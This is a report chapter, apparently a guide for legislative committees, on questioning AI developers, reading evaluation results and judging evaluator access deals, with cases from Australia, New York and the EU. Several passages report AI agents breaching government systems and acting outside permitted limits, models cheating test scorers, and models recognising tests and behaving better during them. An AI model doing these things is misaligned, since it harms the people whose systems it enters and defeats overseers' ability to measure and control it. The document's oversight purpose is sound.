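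The European Parliament cannot compel a company to attend a hearing. Even its committees of inquiry, which investigate breaches of EU law, can only invite witnesses. Parliament can withdraw lobbyists' entry badges, as it did with Amazon's in 2024 after the company declined invitations to discuss its warehouses. When Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg accepted an invitation in 2018, the leaders of the political groups asked all their questions before he answered any, so he could choose which to answer. Members may do better to question the European Commission, which has to answer them and can demand documents from developers under the EU AI Act.

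Witnesses abroad often agree to give evidence by video. This is much better than nothing, but a legislature would find it hard to punish them for lying.

### Australia: two committees and one absence

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government by emailing a publicly listed address on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach.

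A Senate committee under Sarah Hanson-Young, of the Greens, was already studying how AI and data centres affect communities, water and energy. After the breach became public, it wrote to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Neither went. OpenAI said the notice was too short, and a person familiar with Anthropic's position gave the same reason and said the company had asked for another date, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). The invitations had gone out late the week before, so the excuse was fairly good. With three weeks' notice, the senators would have lost some publicity, but a refusal would have been harder to explain.

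OpenAI instead sent Kwon to a joint committee of both houses in Sydney on 6 October. That committee had not asked for either chief executive, according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026). With two inquiries open in the same parliament, OpenAI could decline one and still say it was cooperating. The chairs could have prevented this by agreeing on a single date and witness list.

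Kwon began with an apology. When members asked why OpenAI had taken so long, he said it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. They also asked why nobody had contacted ministers, and he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both explanations are plausible. A committee could test them by asking for the exact day in August when OpenAI found the breach, the name of whoever decided to wait, and the messages in which staff discussed it.

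Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, Information Age wrote. This was his most useful answer, because it is a strong argument for mandatory reporting and a company gains nothing by saying it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome a reporting requirement.

The assurances about other incidents are harder to assess. OpenAI's agents had entered at least five Australian government websites, and Kwon said the company had found no cases in the country beyond those already public, but its review went back only to November 2025. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had searched its transcripts and found no Australian cases. Members would need to know what the search looked for before relying on the result. Kwon also said that live monitoring had let OpenAI warn New South Wales of another hack within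 48 hours. This was a great improvement on June, but it was a single case that OpenAI chose to mention.

The companies also used the inquiry to ask for things. Anthropic wrote in its submission that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the work needed to control them. It also asked for copyright exemptions to train models in Australia, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Google argued that existing laws already covered AI. Committees that hear safety and investment policy on the same afternoon let witnesses spend their time on whichever suits them.

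Six days after the hearing, the joint committee sent early recommendations to the Prime Minister, and on 10 November the government announced mandatory incident reporting and independent evaluation for frontier developers, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The government was already considering a reporting duty before Kwon arrived, so his evidence probably did more to strengthen the case for one than to create it.

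### New York City: four companies under oath

The New York City Council had a smaller jurisdiction but was more willing to use its powers. Meta agreed in September to testify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). All four witnesses appeared by video on 5 October, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers. The civic group BetaNYC published a searchable text in *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

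According to ABC Color, when Julie Menin, the speaker, asked the companies to withhold any model that failed a test, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that outside parties and the American and British governments already took part in its evaluations. This did not answer Menin's request, which was about what happens after a failure and specified testers the company did not pick. A committee that gets this kind of reply could ask the company for the last three tests a model failed before release and what it did after each failure.

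Menin also asked each witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer said "I don't know" and added that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Alice Friend of Google said the science was not yet rigorous enough to give precise figures for some of these risks.

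Friend was probably right. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because they have records of many fires, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. A company without a precise probability can still give a rough range, say what finding would make it stop, or count how often its safeguards have failed. Menin concluded that none of the four could quantify the risk. This was a slight overstatement, since Logan Graham of Anthropic had said the company publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are. She could have asked him for the latest report and the highest estimate in it.

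In her answer, Dwyer also said that OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that the model will stay under human control. By that standard, there ought to be a written case, with an author and a date, for whatever OpenAI was training that day, and the council could ask to read it.

The New York City Council subpoenaed SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, but the company replied by letter that it would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The council then announced that it would go to court, and this threat worked. SpaceX agreed to testify two days later, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. However, the subpoena had asked for Elon Musk "or another representative", and the company sent a government affairs director, who testified by video on 16 October.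 Menin called the testimony not credible. A subpoena that names an engineer or a set of documents gives the company less choice over what evidence it provides.

### What disclosure laws deliver to legislators

Three laws require frontier developers to report to public authorities. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

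| Law | What developers must report | Who receives it | What reaches the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised report; individual reports only if officials pass them on |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours of establishing that one occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports |
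| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with the most capable models, without undue delay; technical documents on request | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No individual reports as a matter of course |

Some of the reporting is public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). They also publish transparency reports about their models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains. Legislators can read these documents without requesting them, though they have the same weaknesses as a system card.

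The confidential part is more informative, and legislators see little of it. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services "may" send incident reports to the Legislature, but must first weigh trade secrets and security. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. A late amendment moved risk assessments of models used internally out of public view, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

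The Legislature's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Three involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and the fourth is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most of the losses of control that OpenAI reported to California's investigators may fall outside this definition. Members should therefore read the report's total with care, because it could be very low even in a bad year.

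The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on actual harm, although signatories to the voluntary code of practice that goes with the Act are asked to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A legislature that writes its own law can do better by including near misses and by requiring the agency to show the individual reports to a named committee in confidence.

Companies may be cautious about what they put in mandatory reports if prosecutors can use the reports against them. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian joint committee proposed barring regulators from basing penalties on what a company must disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This is reasonable when early warning is worth more than a fine, but harder to defend if the company caused the harm by ignoring its own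 rules.

### Trade secrets

Developers have real secrets, such as a model's weights and the methods used to train it, which a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could use. A committee rarely needs these secrets. It more often needs to know how many times agents escaped, when a company told a victim, and who approved a test. Those facts may be embarrassing, but they have little commercial value.

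Trade secrecy does not by itself excuse a witness from answering a congressional subpoena, and a Commons committee can insist on papers a company would rather withhold. Committees in both legislatures usually negotiate, however. A committee might send two members and a technical adviser to read a document on the company's premises, or accept a redacted copy with a list of reasons for each redaction. If a company says that an entire document is secret, staff can ask for its title, date, author and length. Those details are seldom secret, and they help the committee ask for the right pages later.

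### Current and former employees

Employees can tell a committee which documents exist, who objected to a decision and whether staff follow the written rules. Current employees know the company's current practices, but risk the most by speaking. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially".

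Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, told the New York council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also said the companies work on the principle of moving fast and fixing things later. As with the former employees who spoke in London, his account of what he saw is stronger evidence than his forecast. Members could ask him to name three decisions he saw people rush.

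Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of its exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified in New York and London, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms. His willingness to lose this money meets one of Bawn's tests for believing an informant, though he can still be mistaken.

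Employees may still fear being fired for giving evidence. At the New York hearing, members asked Dwyer about reports that OpenAI had fired researchers for sharing information about rogue agents. She said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company says they broke rules on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns. The three dispute this account, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Whichever account is right, the firings may make other employees more reluctant to contact a legislative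 committee.

Whistleblowers have patchy legal protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to state legislators, although California's general whistleblower law covers testimony to a public inquiry about suspected lawbreaking. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill. British employment law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to a member of the House of Commons. Committee staff should explain the relevant rules to potential witnesses before taking any details, and suggest independent legal advice.

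One New York bill would give whistleblowers a share of any fines. The money would make up for some of their lost income, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate, so committees would have to check their evidence more carefully.

The SpaceX session shows how legislators can check testimony by testing a product themselves. Devin Kim, an early employee of the AI unit, told the council that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos*. Menin said she had found within seconds that Grok, the company's chatbot, would generate sexualised images with her own face. Her test supports Kim's account of weak safeguards, but the council would need the internal policy document to establish what the policy said.

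Few claims about frontier AI are that easy to test. For the others, staff can ask the witness for a document's title, date and recipients, and then request it from the company by name, without asking anyone to take a copy. If the claim concerns a meeting, they can look for a second person who attended and has not discussed it with the witness. They should also put the allegation to the company before publishing it, since a specific denial gives them something further to check.

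### Model questions

These questions are in addition to the six on test runs and containment that a committee should send to every developer. They cover the period from 1 January 2026 to the date of the letter. "Incident" means any occasion when a model or agent acted outside its permitted limits, whether or not anyone came to harm.

1. On what date did your staff first use each of your new models for their own work, and which outside evaluators had finished testing it by then?
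2. Which safety evaluations did you run on each released model but leave out of its system card? Give the title and date of each.
3. What risk level did you assign to each model under your own framework, on what date, and who signed the decision? Attach it, with any draft that proposed a different level.
4. How many models did you release, or start to use internally, after they had failed at least one safety test? Name the tests and the person who approved each decision.
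5. How many times did someone waive, weaken or postpone a safety requirement? Attach each written approval.
6. How many incidents did you record, and how many did you report to a public authority? Name the authority and give the date of each report.
7. Who can order a training run or test to stop? How many times did they do so, and what was the longest delay between the first alert and the stop?
8. How much computing power, in total operations, did you use to train your largest model, including all training after the main run? Attach the internal record.
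9. On what date do you expect staff to start using a more capable model than any you have released, and who will decide whether it is safe to do so?
10. What is the title and date of your most recent written estimate of the likelihood of catastrophic harm from your models? Attach it.
11. How many current and former employees have signed terms that limit what they may say about safety? Attach the standard wording.
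12. How many safety concerns did staff raise through internal channels, and how many led to a change? Give the date of the oldest one still open.
13. Which answers or documents have you withheld, who decided to withhold each one, and what specific harm would disclosure to this committee in private cause?

A company can still refuse to answer, but it would be refusing a specific request. The committee should ask a named executive to sign the reply, and ask the company to correct any wrong answer within 14 days of learning that it was wrong. Staff can then compare the reply with what regulators, evaluators and former employees have said, starting with any answer of "none".

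## Reading the results of evaluators

Staff who want to check a developer's answers will usually turn to outside tests. The results often reach a committee as a single number, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completed. That number depends on the evaluator's choices, and another evaluator could reasonably have chosen differently and reported a much higher or lower score for the same model.

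### How an evaluator builds a test

A capability evaluation starts with a set of tasks that represent the ability being measured. Evaluators like tasks with answers that a computer can check, because they are easy to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that AI tends to do best on these tasks, since developers can train models on checkable problems by rewarding right answers. A test made up of them will probably overstate how well a model does at work in general. Faulty tasks have the opposite effect. For example, ExploitGym includes impossible targets, so even a perfect model that followed the rules would score only 60 to 70%.

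The evaluator decides which version of the model to test and what to give the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. A result from an early version may not hold for the released product, because the developer kept training the model.

A model's test results also depend on the tools, instructions and computing power it is given. When AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, the model did better with more computing power, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The test might therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. But AISI also stressed that it had given the model explicit instructions and access, which a criminal would have to arrange without help,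 so the test might overstate the danger in that respect.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for example by rewriting its instructions or letting it try again. It takes time that evaluators often don't have. In 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and expected more elicitation to raise its scores (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). A low score on a rushed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is still good evidence that it has the ability, provided the model didn't cheat.

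An evaluation score can be too high if the scoring program misses cheating, which METR found o3 sometimes did, or too low if the program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Chance can also look like success. In 2026 METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to succeed, but METR checked carefully and found that their gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

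Evaluators often measure how hard a task is by timing people doing it. METR paid its human testers extra for speed or success, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. Testers failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, and METR averaged only the times of those who succeeded. On a hard task these are probably the fastest people, so the average understates how long an ordinary professional would need and makes the AI look less impressive. Timing someone new to a piece of software has the opposite effect, because they need longer than the person who maintains it. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

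A good evaluator also reports how far off the result could be. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for one model had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's own staff call the measure extremely noisy. Newspapers usually print only the central figure. A committee that quotes that figure should also quote the range.

### METR's time horizon

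The time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress, and witnesses are likely to bring it up. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* breaks the calculation into three steps. Researchers find out how long experts take on each task, estimate how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and then find the length at which that chance is 50%.

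For the middle step, METR fits what statisticians call a logistic curve to each model's results, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under seven hours.

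*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days. The model itself may have finished much sooner. The tasks were largely software work with checkable answers.

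Staff can check the trend themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Twenty-seven hours is 32 times as long, which is five doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR's first dataset, covering 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months (METR, 2026). Progress may well have sped up, but METR has also changed the test by adding much longer tasks. As of January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. It also warned that the trend depends on the mix of tasks. A witness who quotes a doubling time should be able to say which years and tasks it covers.

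METR needed harder tasks because the best models were completing most of the old ones. When Mythos reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, some commentators said it had broken the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at the 50% success level, which he considered a low bar, and that the old tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

Results from real workplaces are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which covers the period up to October, reports that agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports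 that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. METR itself asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam concludes from company data that benchmarks badly overstate the length of real tasks AI can do. He has a good case where the work is messy. METR's checkable tasks are a poor guide to whether AI can run a research group, for example. But they may be a fair guide to progress in hacking, because someone who tries to break into a computer knows straight away whether it worked. OpenAI's figures were also improving quickly. Its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and twice that share in October.

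None of these figures measures harm. A committee can't conclude from a 27-hour horizon that criminals will carry out 27-hour attacks, because that also depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold and how well the victims defend themselves. The horizon measures capability rather than propensity, so it also doesn't show whether a model will attack anyone without being told to.

### How fast the evidence ages

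Something that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the growth over a seven-month inquiry is a factor of 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.9. A horizon of 27 hours at the start of the inquiry would be about 104 hours by the end.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 7 months | Growth in 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's earlier estimate for cyber tasks | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
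| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5 months | Slightly slower than AISI's February 2026 estimate for cyber tasks | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 3.9 times | 15 times |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report fourteen months after opening its inquiry. At the fastest of these rates, AI's abilities would have grown 15-fold in that time, and even at METR's old rate they would have grown fourfold. Either would have left the first witnesses' evidence out of date. The 15-fold figure is probably too high, because the fastest rate is recent and may not have applied for the whole period.

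A committee can leave the evidence that goes out of date fastest until last. It can ask about terms of reference, legal powers and the history of an incident early, and request test scores in the month before publication. If a recommendation depends on an earlier score, staff can ask the evaluator shortly before publication whether it is still accurate. It also helps to decide in advance how large a change would matter. If a finding would no longer hold once time horizons had doubled, the committee should treat it as valid for about three and a half months.

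If a model could already do something dangerous in March, better models can almost certainly do it in October. A March finding that the model could not do it is little evidence about whether models can do it in October.

### What a clean result means

Evaluators sometimes report that a model did nothing dangerous in a series of trials. A model that sometimes behaves dangerously can still produce this result by chance. If it behaves dangerously at a true rate p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous behavior in 60 trials is (1 − p)^60. For a model that behaves dangerously 5% of the time, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

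Statisticians usually report the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence. To find it, they set (1 − p)^60, the chance of no occurrences in 60 trials, equal to 0.05, which gives a p of 4.9%. If the rate were any higher, a series with no occurrences would turn up less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 4.9%.

When an evaluator runs more than about 30 trials and sees no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. That rate is about 5% for 60 trials, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000. Anthropic's first search of its records found an attack on an outsider in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 60 such runs would have had roughly one chance in 400 of including an attack, and an evaluator would have needed about 70,000 runs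 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator ran six scenarios with ten slightly different wordings each, the model may have reacted to all ten wordings of a scenario in the same way. In the worst case, the sixty runs count as only six trials, and the rate could be as high as 39%.

Clean trials also count for less if the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek account of a Guardian story. If a model recognised half of its 60 clean trials as tests, only the other 30 are good evidence of how it behaves in use, and its rate of bad behaviour could be nearly 10%. Members should ask how the evaluator looked for signs of recognition and how many trials showed none.

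### Who the evaluators are

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need developers' money, but developers can refuse it access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led to changes before release. AISI has published some of its results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests.

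Its American counterpart, CAISI, grew out of the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024, OpenAI offered that institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. CAISI can draw on the government's expertise, but it belongs to a department that can change its priorities, as Khanna's complaint about unpublished results suggests.

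METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and AI companies give it free use of their models but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Apollo Research specialises in studying deception and sabotage by models. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's system card of 9 July, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. In the same week, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on that model. Members could ask whether any of Apollo's tests ran hundreds of agents together, though the attack doesn't show that Apollo missed anything.

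What METR and Apollo can see and publish depends on their agreements with each developer, and these changed considerably in the autumn.

### The access agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were more generous than that suggests. Six METR staff received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

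Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Only METR has these publication terms. SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

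Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's report of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors.

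This report is awkward for a legislature to use because outsiders cannot check its reasoning, even though its conclusion could matter a great deal to a new law and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of its findings. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A committee could take that table into a closed session and ask Anthropic for the missing items, starting with any that METR thought might count against its conclusion.

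Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on its trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed after METR's first review. Committees should ask every evaluator for a similar record.

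OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". The actual terms are narrower, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) sets out in detail:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest to date that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward.
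- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information, though it cannot ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. The company can also ask assessors to delay publication. Even a six-week delay matters, because the horizon would grow by a third in that time if it doubles every 3.6 months, and OpenAI could release a model before the report on it appears.

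OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so members can ask how many confirmations it requested and how many OpenAI refused. Apollo may be able to answer without revealing anything confidential.

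Critics quoted by the station also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. That criticism seems fair, but the different terms also give legislators a reason to question the assessors separately, since one may have seen what another could not. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a gap that matters more to legislators.

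| Evaluator | Access | Funding | Publication | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | By agreement with developers | UK government | Publishes some results; ministers don't say which models it is testing | Part of a government department; can't demand a model or stop a release |
| CAISI | By agreement with developers | US government | Publishes some results | Part of the Commerce Department |
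| METR | Close to an employee's at Anthropic; one training run in its first OpenAI assessment | Philanthropy, plus free use of models | No veto at Anthropic; both companies can redact | Private; no legal powers |
| Apollo Research | Selected models, records and staff at OpenAI | A committee should ask who pays for each test | Two reports on OpenAI, with redactions and limits on using interviews | Private; no legal powers |

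AISI and CAISI are less exposed to financial pressure, and METR currently has the best access to one company. None of the four can make a developer cooperate, so a committee should ask each evaluator what it requested and did not get.

### How official judgements reach a parliament

Most legislators will never read an evaluation. They hear a minister or regulator describe one, and details get lost. AISI's November letter to Andy Burnham is a good example.

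Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, signed the letter. They drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Anthropic reported that Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported that its average researcher directed agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, compared with half a day at the start of the year.

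AISI acknowledged that many of the statistics came from developers' internal estimates. Anyone who attributes them to "the government's AI Security Institute" gives them more authority than they have. The agents' six days, for instance, may include a lot of work that nobody needed. Members could ask AISI which figures it had checked against the companies' records, and which of its conclusions would still hold without the developers' estimates.

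The wording also changed as others repeated AISI's finding. AISI said it was "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. Burnham read that sentence aloud to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The next day, 10 Downing Street left out the uncertainty in its summary, writing that AI "is advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control". ITPro put "AI could soon operate without human control" in its headline.

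AISI shared Downing Street's concern, writing that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. But AISI also gave reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data, which were not in the passages LBC quoted from Burnham's reading. AISI noted that Anthropic had not yet seen any fully autonomous development of new models. Staff should work from the letter itself, which the government published on the day Burnham spoke.

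Committees can also ask public bodies directly for their judgement. Besides the Bank of England, the Commons Treasury Committee wrote about frontier AI in June to the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms behave (Treasury Committee's *Correspondence to FCA on frontier AI models, dated 25 June 2026* (2026)), and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence (Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026)). Collecting evidence this way takes few resources, and staff can compare how different bodies see the same models.

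The Bank replied on 9 July, and the committee published its answer five days later (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from Bank of England on frontier AI models*, 2026). The NCSC replied on 16 July, but the committee did not publish its answer until 2 September (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). Hugging Face announced its break-in on the day the NCSC replied, so both replies came before the public knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Anyone who first read the NCSC's reply in September was reading an outdated view. A one-line email from the committee in August, asking whether the NCSC still stood by its answer, would have dealt with this.

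Regulators often rely on tests run by others. When a regulator tells a committee whether a model is a serious risk, members should ask which results the regulator has seen, who produced them, and whether it read the full report or a summary.

### A checklist for reading an evaluation

Committee staff can send these questions to the evaluator and attach the answers to the members' briefing. Staff can ask most of them without technical training, and an evaluator that has done careful work should be able to answer them within a few days.

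1. Which model and version did you test, and on what dates? Is it the version the public or the developer's staff now use?
2. What ability do the tasks stand for, who chose them, and which important parts of the real activity do they leave out?
3. What tools, instructions, computing power and access did the model have? Were its safeguards on or off?
4. How long did you spend trying to improve its performance, and were scores still rising when you stopped?
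5. Who or what scored the answers, and how did you check for cheating and for wrongly rejected answers?
6. Which people did you compare the model with, how many were there, and which human times did you estimate instead of measuring?
7. What is the range of uncertainty around the main result, and how much would it change with a different mix of tasks?
8. If you found nothing dangerous, how many independent trials did you run? Divide 3 by that number for the highest rate the result still allows.
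9. Did the model show signs of recognising the test, and what happens to the result if you leave those trials out?
10. Who paid for the work, and what else do you receive from the developer?
11. What did you ask to see and not get, and which staff could you not interview?
12. What did the developer redact, delay or refuse to confirm, and would a reader who saw it be more worried or less?
13. Which figures did the developer supply, and which of them did you check?
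14. What have you learned since you finished that would change your conclusion?

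## What limits a legislature's own fact-finding

Even when an evaluator gives good answers, a committee needs someone who can judge them and enough time to follow them up, and most legislatures are short of both. Legislatures also depend on the government and the AI companies for much of what they know. Fixing these problems costs money that legislators are often reluctant to spend on themselves.

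### Few technical staff

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had three staff, including a clerk and a policy analyst, on its inquiry into large language models in 2023 and 2024. A team of that size has to arrange the hearings, read the submissions and draft the report, which leaves little time to check technical claims.

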